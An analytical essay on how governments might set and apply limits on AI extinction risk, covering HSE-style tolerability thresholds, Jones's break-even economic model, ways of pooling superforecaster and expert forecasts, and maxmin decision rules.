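A survey of 933 Australians gives some idea of public preferences. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

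These answers imply very different limits. Someone who takes four flights a year for 78 years runs a total risk of about 0.001%. If half of the respondents refused a 1% risk and half accepted it, the median respondent's limit in that trade was around 1%, roughly a thousand times higher. People may have endorsed "as safe as flying" without a number in mind, or the promise of longer lives may have persuaded some of them to accept more danger. The tournament organisers also found, when they questioned the public, that small probabilities in surveys need careful handling.

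Noetel also found that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This shows that many people would give up a decade of benefits for a large reduction in risk, but not that they would tolerate the remaining 0.5%. Catastrophe is also a broader outcome than extinction, so someone who rejects a 1% risk of catastrophe would presumably reject a 1% risk of extinction too.

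### From one year to 78 years

Let *a* be the chance of extinction in any one year, given that humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving that year is 1 − *a*, and the chance of surviving *n* such years in a row is (1 − *a*)^*n*. Whatever is left over is the chance of extinction at some point during those years, which gives the conversion:

cumulative limit = 1 − (1 − annual limit)^years

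A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is equivalent to 1 − 0.9999^78, or 0.78%, over 78 years. Multiplying 0.01% by 78 gives almost the same answer because the annual risk is so small. Multiplying overstates larger risks. A 1% annual risk comes to 54% over 78 years, but multiplying gives 78%.

| Limit | Per year | Over 78 years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% | Risktec |
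| Maximum for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.78% | Risktec |
| Broadly acceptable for one person | 1 in a million | 0.0078% | Risktec |
| Nuclear meltdown, Russell's figure | 1 in 10 million | 0.00078% | Whitworth |
| Extinction, Russell's looser figure | 1 in 100 million | 0.000078% | Whitworth |
| Extinction, Russell's stricter figure | 1 in a billion | 0.0000078% | Whitworth |

The starting date makes little difference. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to 0.74% over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100.

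Russell told Whitworth that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Multiplying his looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year by 100,000, or his stricter limit of 1 in a billion by a million, gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. On that reading, Russell thinks AI exposes everyone to the highest risk that HSE tolerates for a worker. Over 78 years, this would add up to 7.5%, above the experts' median of 3%. With the base range, the multiple would be about 5,000 to 39,000 for the looser limit and ten times that for the stricter one.

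The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, and the tournament's forecasts do not fit that assumption. The medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply these average annual risks:

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

A government that accepted the experts' medians and checked them each year against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would see no breach until 2031. By then the dangerous systems might already exist. A cumulative limit avoids this problem because it counts the later risk from the start. But it permits a single year with a 0.78% risk if the other 77 years have none, so a rule-maker who dislikes sudden danger might also want an annual limit.

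Extending a short-term forecast across the century is even riskier. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead at Anthropic, gives a greater than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. A constant risk that reached 10% in ten years would reach 56% in 78 years. But Hubinger need not accept that figure, because he might think that most of the danger comes when AI first surpasses humans and that people who survive that period will be fairly safe.

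A limit on extinction risk by 2100 doesn't cover the risk after that. Russell compares a future with AI more powerful than humans to putting the whole world on a plane that never lands. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of extinction over 1,000 years would be about 9.5%.

### One person's risk and everyone's

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the annual probability that a single person dies, from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. It also points out that AI has no societally accepted risk tolerance of either kind. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, proper regulation has to address both danger to individuals and societal concerns, including fairness and the public reaction to a major disaster. Burnup and Smith observe that HSE's *Reducing Risks,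 Protecting People* clearly defines the boundaries for individual risk but only gives guidance on societal risk.

An individual limit still caps the acceptable extinction risk. If extinction left fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion people, each person would have less than a one in a million chance of surviving. A 3% chance of extinction therefore means practically everyone has a 3% chance of dying that way. Anyone who holds that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year can't consistently accept a higher annual probability of extinction.

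The 0.78% ceiling on extinction risk should be a little lower, because it makes no allowance for deaths from AI that fall short of extinction. If each AI catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly 10% of humans, the tournament's medians for catastrophe and extinction would together imply that the average person's chance of dying from AI by 2100 is about 0.56% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts.

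The number of people exposed is also a reason to set the limit far below the ceiling. If 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of being killed by it, one of them dies every ten years on average. For eight billion people, the same individual risk means an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Safety engineers often require accidents that kill more people to be less frequent. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years, and lowers the tolerated frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Its limit for extinction would be 1 in 800 billion a year, which is much stricter than Russell's figures.

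Another reason for strictness is that, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, older industries improved their safety practices after accidents, and an irreversible global disaster would remove that chance. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and an individual limit does not count those people. Finally, Russell asks what gives anyone the right to risk human extinction without first asking for consent.

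The case against extra strictness is that the people at risk from advanced AI are also the people who might benefit from it. A chemical plant, by contrast, endangers its neighbours partly for the sake of customers who live elsewhere, so the neighbours have a special claim to protection. If each person would accept a 0.5% risk for their own share of AI's benefits, it is hard to see why that risk should be less acceptable when eight billion people take it together.

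According to AI Directory, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a small chance of extinction from AI might be acceptable, because everyone now alive will otherwise die and AI could help people escape ageing and death. On this view, the limit should be based on each person's prospects, which may justify a looser limit than HSE's.

Expected-value calculations also account for scale without a special penalty. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. This method already counts every death, so adding a stricter limit because the deaths come all at once would count the same lives twice.

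A more practical objection is that nobody could show that a system meets a limit of 1 in a billion. Schuett and colleagues report that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking. A limit that no developer can show it meets amounts to a ban. Russell would probably accept a ban for now, since he told Whitworth that humanity should not board the plane unless it is "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job".

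Bostrom's argument works best for people who care only about those alive today and think that most of them would accept the gamble. The Australian survey gives some reason to doubt that most would, since half the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even for 20 more years of life. Gowers's figure of eight million also leaves out future generations, so anyone who values them can set a stricter limit for that reason without double-counting. 0.78% is therefore a lenient test limit by the standards of safety regulation.

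### Common errors

Comparing an annual limit directly with a forecast for the whole century makes the limit look much stricter than it is. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times an annual limit of 0.01%, but only about half of that limit once it is converted to cover the century. The experts' 3% is 300 times the annual limit, but about four times the converted one.

Per-flight figures can cause the same confusion. Noetel compares aviation's 1 in 30 million per flight with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and describes AI as at least 4,000 times riskier. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives a ratio of 600,000, so the factor of 4,000 seems to come from comparing deaths per year instead. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day.

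Applying a limit for one plant or one AI model to a whole technology is also a mistake. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, makes each operator build its own safety case, and the total risk depends on how many operators there are. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a meltdown, the chance of a meltdown somewhere would be about 1 in 25,000 a year. Likewise, if twelve AI companies each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction every year, the total risk over 78 years would be 8.9%. Keeping the total annual risk to 1 in 10,000 would mean limiting each company to about 1 in 120,000 a year.

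Some companies' policies make this problem worse. In the versions that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little risk if another developer had already built dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Several companies could each say this truthfully while the total risk exceeded a government's limit.

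Targets and limits are easy to confuse because regulators sometimes turn one into the other. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* describes how British nuclear inspectors renamed the "Basic Safety Limit" the "Basic Safety Level". The limit had marked the edge of what was tolerable, but operators could exceed the new level if they had an extremely robust assessment that risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Legal limits remained separate. Schuett and colleagues similarly define a threshold as a point above which developers need additional mitigations, so a project that crosses one does not necessarily have to stop.

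HSE's maximum tolerable risk to the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. Using its lower boundary of 1 in a million as the maximum would make the limit a hundred times stricter. HSE tolerates risks between the two boundaries only if they have been made as low as reasonably practicable. The boundaries convert to 0.0078% and 0.78%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% would be tolerable only if developers had met that condition.

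## Expected utility: pooling the estimates and finding the break-even risk

Expected utility weighs the gain from AI against the danger, whereas HSE's limit caps the danger regardless of the gain. A government using expected utility therefore needs a single probability of extinction and a value for successful AI. From that value it can calculate the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which expected gains and losses balance. It should proceed if its own probability is below the break-even risk and hold off if it is above.

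### Three outcomes on one scale

If the government holds, humanity continues without advanced AI. If it proceeds, AI either succeeds or causes extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that calculating an expected loss from extinction requires an explicit choice of how to value that loss.

This is less daunting than it sounds, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. An analyst can set extinction at 0 and holding at 1 while assuming only that holding is better. The value of successful AI is then the only number left to choose. If *d* is the break-even risk, that value is 1/(1 − *d*). Proceeding succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of extinction, and is worth nothing otherwise, so:

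value of proceeding = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*)

When *p* equals *d*, proceeding is worth 1, the same as holding. When *p* is smaller, proceeding is worth more than 1, so the government should go ahead.

If the break-even risk is 4.9%, successful AI is worth 1.052, or about 5% more than holding. At 1.9% it is worth 1.019, and at 0.78% it is worth 1.008. The unit is the value of the whole future without advanced AI, including the rest of everyone's life, so 5% is a large gain, even though it may look small for a technology that might cure cancer.

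### Treating a tolerance limit as a break-even risk

Two of the test limits, 1.9% and 4.9%, were break-even risks from the start. The third, 0.78%, is HSE's limit for the public converted to 78 years. To treat it as a break-even risk, an analyst has to pretend that a rule-maker weighed the benefits of AI against extinction and arrived at 0.78%.

A break-even risk rises with the benefits. If researchers learned that AI would also end dementia, *d* would go up, but HSE's limit would not change, because it protects people from having to bear a large risk for someone else's gain.

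Meeting a limit also doesn't make a project worthwhile. A machine with a 0.5% chance of causing extinction and no benefits would meet the 0.78% limit, though nobody should build it. Its break-even risk in the payoff model is zero. HSE deals with such cases separately, through its ALARP requirement.

Finally, the conversion makes the limit less sharp. A regulator treats a risk of 0.79% as a breach of a 0.78% limit, but under expected utility, proceeding at 0.79% is worth 0.9999, only slightly less than holding. The conversion is still worth making because all five decision rules compare the values of options, and a limit alone doesn't provide those values.

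### Deriving the break-even risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones worked out how much extinction risk standard economic assumptions would justify. He imagines a planner who can adopt an AI that raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone immediately. The planner should adopt the AI if the risk is below a cutoff, *d*.

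The calculation starts with how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if the coefficient is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. A coefficient of 1 gives log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. At 2 or 3, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

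Take a coefficient of 3, and let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's US average. The utility of one year is then:

*u*(*c*) = 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²)

This equals 6 today and can never exceed 6.5. The 6 comes from what Americans appear willing to pay for safety. Jones values a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million over 40 remaining years, or around $250,000 per year. Average consumption is about $40,000 per year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

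The next step adds up all future years. Jones discounts them by 1% a year for impatience, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for the annual chance of dying. At a combined 2%, utility of 6.5 a year forever has a total value of 6.5/0.02, or 325. Actual utility falls short of the ceiling by 0.5 at first, and the gap shrinks at twice the rate of growth because the formula squares consumption. Subtracting the gap gives:

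- without AI, 325 − 0.5/(0.02 + 2 × 0.02) = 316.7
- with AI, 325 − 0.5/(0.02 + 2 × 0.10) = 322.7

The break-even risk is 1 − 316.7/322.7, or 1.9%. Ordinary growth already yields 316.7 of a possible 325, so faster growth can't add much. Even a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, would raise the total only to 325, which puts the break-even risk at 2.6%.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
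|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near-log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With near-log utility there is effectively no ceiling, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for faster growth. But a planner with log utility still rejects some risks. In a simpler model in the same paper, the risk builds up for as long as the AI runs. At a risk of 1% a year, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years and consumption rises 55-fold, but at 2% a year the planner never switches it on.

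The 4.9% figure is less secure than the 1.9%. Jones published a version of the paper in 2024, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) summarises that version's cutoff as "2% or less" for risk aversion of either 2 or 3. The 4.9% therefore comes from the 2023 working paper, whose equations do produce it.

### Whose preferences?

The choice of risk aversion matters more than almost anything else in the table, and the evidence for its value comes from how people handle money. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. Jones's value of 3 is very cautious by that standard. With a value of 1.5, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10%, more than three times the AI experts' median.

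People also differ in how much risk they tolerate. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), quotes Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. This is a good reason not to use AI companies' own risk tolerance to set the break-even risk.

Wealth also matters, because an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person. With risk aversion of 2, Jones's equations give a break-even risk of 10% for someone who consumes half the US average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. Jones infers that poorer countries might be more willing to gamble on AI.

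Extra growth might justify the most risk for people in poorer countries, but experts expect them to gain the least of it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* calls it naive to assume that AI would benefit everyone uniformly, and recent forecasts support the complaint. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that its expert panel made in June and July 2026. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than double their recent rate. For emerging and developing economies, the median is close to 6%, about what they averaged in the 2000s.

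Jones's assumption of 10% growth looks optimistic even for rich countries, since the median expert in the same forecasts gave growth that fast only a one-in-ten chance. At 5% growth, with mortality unchanged, the break-even risk drops from 4.9% to 3.2% for risk aversion of 2 and from 1.9% to 1.3% for risk aversion of 3.

### Why another model gives far lower cutoffs

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner also calculate break-even risks, some of them thousands of times lower than Jones's. Their planner discounts the future by 3% a year and expects growth of 30% with AI, against 1.75% without it. The tolerable risk of immediate extinction is about 45% with log utility, 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5 and 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. The middle figure appears once in their text as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and their later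 discussion uses the correct figure.

On these numbers, a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would hold even when using the superforecasters' estimate, although the assumed growth is three times as fast as in Jones's model. This is because a year of life is worth a different amount in each model.

Jones sets that value at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set it indirectly, by giving a person zero utility at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. The 47,000 looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would mean a person could survive on one dollar a year. With the minimum set that low, utility today is already so close to its upper limit that growth adds almost nothing.

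| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Value of a year of life that it implies, in years of consumption | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

The last column keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of life. At a risk aversion of 2 and consumption of $40,000, their setting makes one year of life worth about $1.9 billion, while American policymakers value a whole life at around $10 million. If today's consumption were instead 50 times the minimum, the cutoff at the same risk aversion would be about 1.1%, roughly a thousand times theirs.

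Their very low cutoffs are therefore weak evidence that ordinary caution about money rules out AI. Jones's figures are better grounded because they start from trade-offs people make between money and safety. But those trade-offs also limit the figures, because nobody has ever bought or sold a small reduction in the risk of everyone dying together.

The ceiling may also be too low. The Effective Altruism Forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products may improve the best life money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If AI raised the ceiling in this way, the benefits of success would be larger, and so would *d*.

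### Longer lives

Halving mortality raises the break-even risk from 1.9% to 26.5% for a planner with risk aversion of 3. This is because extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, while extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Lower mortality also offsets extinction risk directly, because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe both deprive a person of the rest of their life.

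The size of the effect follows from the discount rate. At a combined rate of 2% a year, an endless stream of years counts as 1/0.02, or 50 years. If mortality falls from 1% to 0.5%, the combined rate drops to 1.5% and the stream counts as 66.7 years. Since 50 is three-quarters of 66.7, a planner would accept a risk of about 25% for the longer lives alone. This is why the cutoffs for risk aversion of 2 and 3 are close together once mortality halves.

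*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to a patient's decision about surgery. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. A patient could therefore sensibly accept a risk of death from surgery that would be unacceptable for a car journey.

The break-even risk then depends on how many years of life AI would add. In Jones's model, halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect a far smaller gain. US life expectancy is now 79, and their median forecast for 2100 is 95 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly. The rapid forecast is 16 years above today's figure but only ten above the slow forecast, and the ten-year difference is the better measure of what holding would give up.

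Raising life expectancy from 100 to 110 years in Jones's model, with 10% growth, gives these results:

| Risk aversion | No gain in lifespan | Ten extra years | Hundred extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 26.5% |

A tenth of the assumed gain still lifts both cutoffs above the experts' 3%. But the table overstates the case for AI, because the model assumes mortality falls on the day of adoption, while the panel's forecast is for 2100. If mortality stayed at 1% until 2100 and then fell all at once, the cutoff for risk aversion of 3 would be about 2.9% instead of 6.4%. If mortality fell steadily over the rest of the century, the cutoff would be about 4.3%, or 3.7% with growth of 5% instead of 10%.

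A government that uses these forecasts to estimate the benefits should estimate the danger under similar assumptions. The extra ten years assume rapid progress, so the fairest comparison is with the tournament medians that assume AGI by 2070, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Including longer lives raises the figures being compared, but the break-even risk of 3.7% falls between the two medians, so they still support opposite decisions.

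### Later deaths and later generations

Jones's planner faces extinction on the day of adoption. The tournament's forecasts, however, cover the period to 2100, and its AI experts placed well over half of the risk after 2050. A later extinction makes the gamble better for people who discount the future, because they enjoy the benefits first. With risk aversion of 3 and no gain in lifespan, the break-even risk would rise from 1.9% to about 5.1% if extinction came 50 years after adoption. Growiec and Prettner find a larger proportional rise with risk aversion of 1.5, from 0.28% for immediate extinction to about 1.2% for extinction after 50 years.

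That calculation gives little weight to anyone born late in the century. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* describes how this argument has shaped published estimates of the value of preventing asteroid strikes and pandemics.

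Concern for later generations lowers the break-even risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but can raise it if AI does. Jones represents this concern by lowering the discount rate, before mortality, from 1% to −0.45%. The rate can be negative because it already accounts for births. For a singularity and risk aversion of 3, the break-even risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises from 26.9% to 91%.

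The reversal happens because later generations would live longer too. With births per person held constant, lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives great weight to those extra people. Jones checks whether population growth alone drives the result by imagining a world with a fixed number of births each year in which AI doubles everyone's lifespan. In that world, a planner who doesn't discount at all would still accept a 50% risk.

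Both calculations assume that a society that holds never achieves longer lives in any other way. If it could develop the same medicine a century later without the gamble, holding would mean forgoing only a hundred years of longer lives, a very small part of a future that might last for millions of years. The acceptable risk for someone who cares equally about every generation would then be tiny. The 91% figure therefore depends on gambling now being humanity's only way to get the benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk further, and that the cutoffs apply only from that point.

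Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that natural selection should favour more aversion to a risk everyone shares than to an equal risk each person runs separately. A planner who shares that aversion would need a lower *d* than any in Jones's table.

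Of these corrections, longer lives and later deaths raise the break-even risk, while slower growth and an extra aversion to extinction lower it. The test limits of 1.9% and 4.9% are reasonable for a planner who expects only growth, but would be too strict for one who is confident of large medical gains.

### Pooling the two medians

Expected utility needs one probability, and the base range has two ends. There are several defensible ways to combine 0.38% and 3%.

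| Method | Calculation | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.38% + 3%)/2 | 1.69% |
| Geometric mean of odds | multiply the two odds, take the square root, convert back to a probability | 1.07% |
| Weighting by headcount | (88 × 0.38% + 29 × 3%)/117 | 1.03% |

The **arithmetic mean** suits expected utility best. If a minister thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability imply that she should put the chance of extinction at the average of 0.38% and 3%, which is 1.69%. She would reach the same decision if she worked out the value of proceeding on each group's estimate and averaged the two values. For example, with a break-even risk of 1.9%, proceeding is worth 1.015 on the superforecasters' estimate and 0.989 on the experts'. The average is 1.002, which is also the value of proceeding at a risk of 1.69%.

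The drawback is that the higher estimate dominates the mean. If the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%, the mean would have dropped only from 1.69% to 1.5%. A forecaster's care in distinguishing a small probability from a minuscule one therefore has almost no effect on the result.

The **geometric mean of odds** takes proper account of such differences. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, this method would have given less than 0.02%.

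The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence better, because the order of updating and pooling doesn't change the result. Suppose both groups see a warning sign that multiplies their odds of extinction by 20. The arithmetic mean gives 22.7% if the groups update before their estimates are averaged, but 25.6% if the average is updated instead. The geometric mean of odds gives 17.8% either way.

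This method makes most sense if the two medians are noisy estimates of the same quantity, each as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor. It makes less sense if one group understands AI and the other doesn't. A single estimate of zero also makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other estimates are, because the method multiplies the odds together.

**Weighting by headcount** counts every forecaster equally, whichever group they belong to. It is the weakest of the three methods. The group sizes, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, reflect whom the organisers recruited and who stayed to the end. If they had found another 59 AI experts with the same median, the result would have been 1.69%. The superforecasters' estimates are also not independent, since many of them know one another and use similar methods.

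Any weighted average depends on how much weight the experts get, so finding the weight at which the verdict changes is more informative than picking a single weight. If the experts' weight is *w*, the pooled estimate is 0.38% + 2.62% × *w*. It passes 0.78% when *w* is about 15% and 1.9% when *w* is 58%. It can't reach 4.9%, because its maximum is 3%.

All of these methods assume that the two groups answered the same question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that estimates may disagree because they concern different circumstances, such as what safeguards exist or how independently AI systems act. The tournament gave everyone the same wording, but if the superforecasters' 0.38% applies to a world with strict rules and the experts' 3% to a world without them, the average applies to neither. A government would then do better to ask which world its decision will create.

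### Means and medians

Pooling the medians leaves out the disagreement within each group. Each median is only its group's middle estimate, but expected utility requires an average over everyone whose view counts.

If four of five equally credible advisers put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the fifth puts it at 20%, the median is 0.1%. But a government that thinks each adviser has a one-in-five chance of being right faces a risk of about 4.1%, nearly all of it from the fifth adviser's estimate. Using the median would mean ignoring that adviser altogether, because the median would still be 0.1% if the fifth estimate were 90%.

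Surveys report medians because a mean is easy to distort. One person who types 50% to mean "no idea" can shift the mean of a small group by more than a percentage point. Medians also did well on the tournament's short-run questions. The median is the better summary if the differences within a group are mostly mistakes, but the mean is better if they come from different theories of what AI will do.

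There is reason to think that the differences among AI experts are more than mistakes. Growiec and Prettner cite a survey that found two polarised camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. The middle estimate in such a group may be close to what few of its members believe.

The tournament's quartiles set a minimum for each group's mean. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, the next quarter at least 3%, the next at least 0.25%, and the rest at least zero. If every expert gave the lowest answer possible for their quarter, the mean would be about 3.8%. The same calculation for superforecasters, using their median of 0.38% and upper quartile of 1%, gives a minimum of about 0.35%. The average of the two groups' means is therefore at least about 2.1%, compared with 1.69% for the average of their medians.

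### The three limits

With the standard inputs, the value of proceeding comes out as follows. Holding is always worth 1.

| Probability of extinction | Limit of 0.78% | Limit of 1.9% | Limit of 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters alone) | 1.004, proceed | 1.015, proceed | 1.048, proceed |
| 1.03% (headcount) | 0.997, hold | 1.009, proceed | 1.041, proceed |
| 1.07% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.997, hold | 1.008, proceed | 1.040, proceed |
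| 1.69% (arithmetic mean) | 0.991, hold | 1.002, proceed | 1.034, proceed |
| 3% (experts alone) | 0.978, hold | 0.989, hold | 1.020, proceed |

Under the 4.9% limit, a government should proceed whichever group it believes. Under the 0.78% limit, it should hold unless it gives the experts less than about 15% of the weight. Giving the experts so little weight would require great confidence in the superforecasters, which their record on AI progress doesn't justify.

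The 1.9% limit is much closer. All three pooling methods favour proceeding, but with the arithmetic mean the advantage is only 0.2% of the value of holding, and modest changes would remove it. One such change is to give the experts 60% of the weight instead of half, and one argument for doing so is that they better foresaw AI's recent progress. Using means instead of medians would also favour holding, since that gives a risk of at least 2.1%, which is above the limit.

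Assuming that someone builds AGI, the superforecaster and expert medians are 1% and 6%. Their arithmetic mean is 3.5%, and their geometric mean of odds is about 2.5%. On either figure, a government with a 1.9% limit should hold, and one with a 4.9% limit should still proceed.

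## Maxmin and alpha-maxmin: judging by the worst case or a weighted mix

To use expected utility, a government has to decide how much weight to give the AI experts relative to the superforecasters, and it may have no good basis for that number. Under maxmin, it doesn't need that number, because it compares options only by their lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities. Alpha-maxmin also gives some weight to each option's highest expected utility.

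### The reasoning behind maxmin

If EU(*f*, *p*) is the expected utility of option *f* when the probability of extinction is *p*, maxmin picks the option with the highest score, defined as:

score(*f*) = the lowest value of EU(*f*, *p*) for any *p* in the range

The standard justification comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. They start from a version of Ellsberg's experiment with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B holds black and red balls in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn pays $100. People tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A. As with the ninety marbles, no single probability can explain this pattern.

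Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability. She instead considers a set of probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the set. If urn B might contain no black balls, or no red ones, she values a bet on either color at zero.

The paper lists conditions on a person's preferences and proves that they hold exactly when she chooses by maxmin with some set of probabilities. Most of these conditions are familiar from expected utility theory. For example, she can compare any two options, and if one option is at least as good as another in every circumstance, she likes it at least as much.

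The less familiar uncertainty-aversion axiom requires that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose she is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B. Someone draws a ball, hides it, and tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two bets she holds. Whatever the colour of the ball, she now has a 50% chance of winning, so the coin has removed the ambiguity. The axiom lets her prefer this hedge to either bet, whereas someone who maximises expected utility must value all three equally. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep a weaker version of the usual independence condition, under which mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses her preference between them, because a sure thing can't hedge anything.

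Neither proceeding nor holding hedges the danger of AI. A hedge would have to do better when extinction is more likely, and holding is worth 1 at every probability. The uncertainty-aversion axiom therefore has no effect on this choice, and the verdict depends on the range of probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set of probabilities from a person's own choices, and their theorem doesn't require that set to match published forecasts. A minister could satisfy every axiom with a range of 0.38% to 3% or 0.38% to 1%. To justify using 3%, she has to argue separately that the experts' estimate is credible enough to include.

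### The verdict at 3%

In the payoff model used for expected utility, proceeding is worth (1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the break-even risk, and holding is worth 1. The value of proceeding falls as *p* rises, so the worst case is the upper end of the range, 3%. A government using maxmin should therefore proceed only if *d* is above 3%.

The government should therefore hold under the 0.78% and 1.9% limits and proceed under the 4.9% limit.

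The lower end of the range doesn't affect the three verdicts, which would be the same if the superforecasters had said one in a billion or 2.9%. A government that adopts maxmin because it can't choose between the two groups therefore acts as if it had asked only the experts. That is reasonable if it wants the best guaranteed expected value, but it should not describe the result as a compromise.

### Worst probability and worst outcome

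The phrase "worst case" can also suggest extinction itself. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed an older rule that does compare options by their worst outcomes, without using probabilities. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates it with a choice of stocks. One pays 37, 25 or 23, depending on the state of the economy, and another pays 22, 76 or 25. An investor following Wald's rule prefers the first because its lowest payoff is 23, compared with 22 for the second, even though the second pays 51 more in the middle state.

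For AI, the worst outcome of proceeding is extinction, which is worth 0, while holding is worth 1 in the payoff model. Wald's rule therefore forbids proceeding at any extinction probability above zero, whether 3% or one in a billion. Safety research could change this result only by eliminating the risk completely.

This verdict also depends on a simplification in the model. The value of 1 for holding averages over everything that might happen without advanced AI, including extinction from an asteroid or a pandemic. If an analyst listed those outcomes separately, the worst outcome of holding would be extinction too. The two options would tie at 0, and Wald's rule would no longer favor holding.

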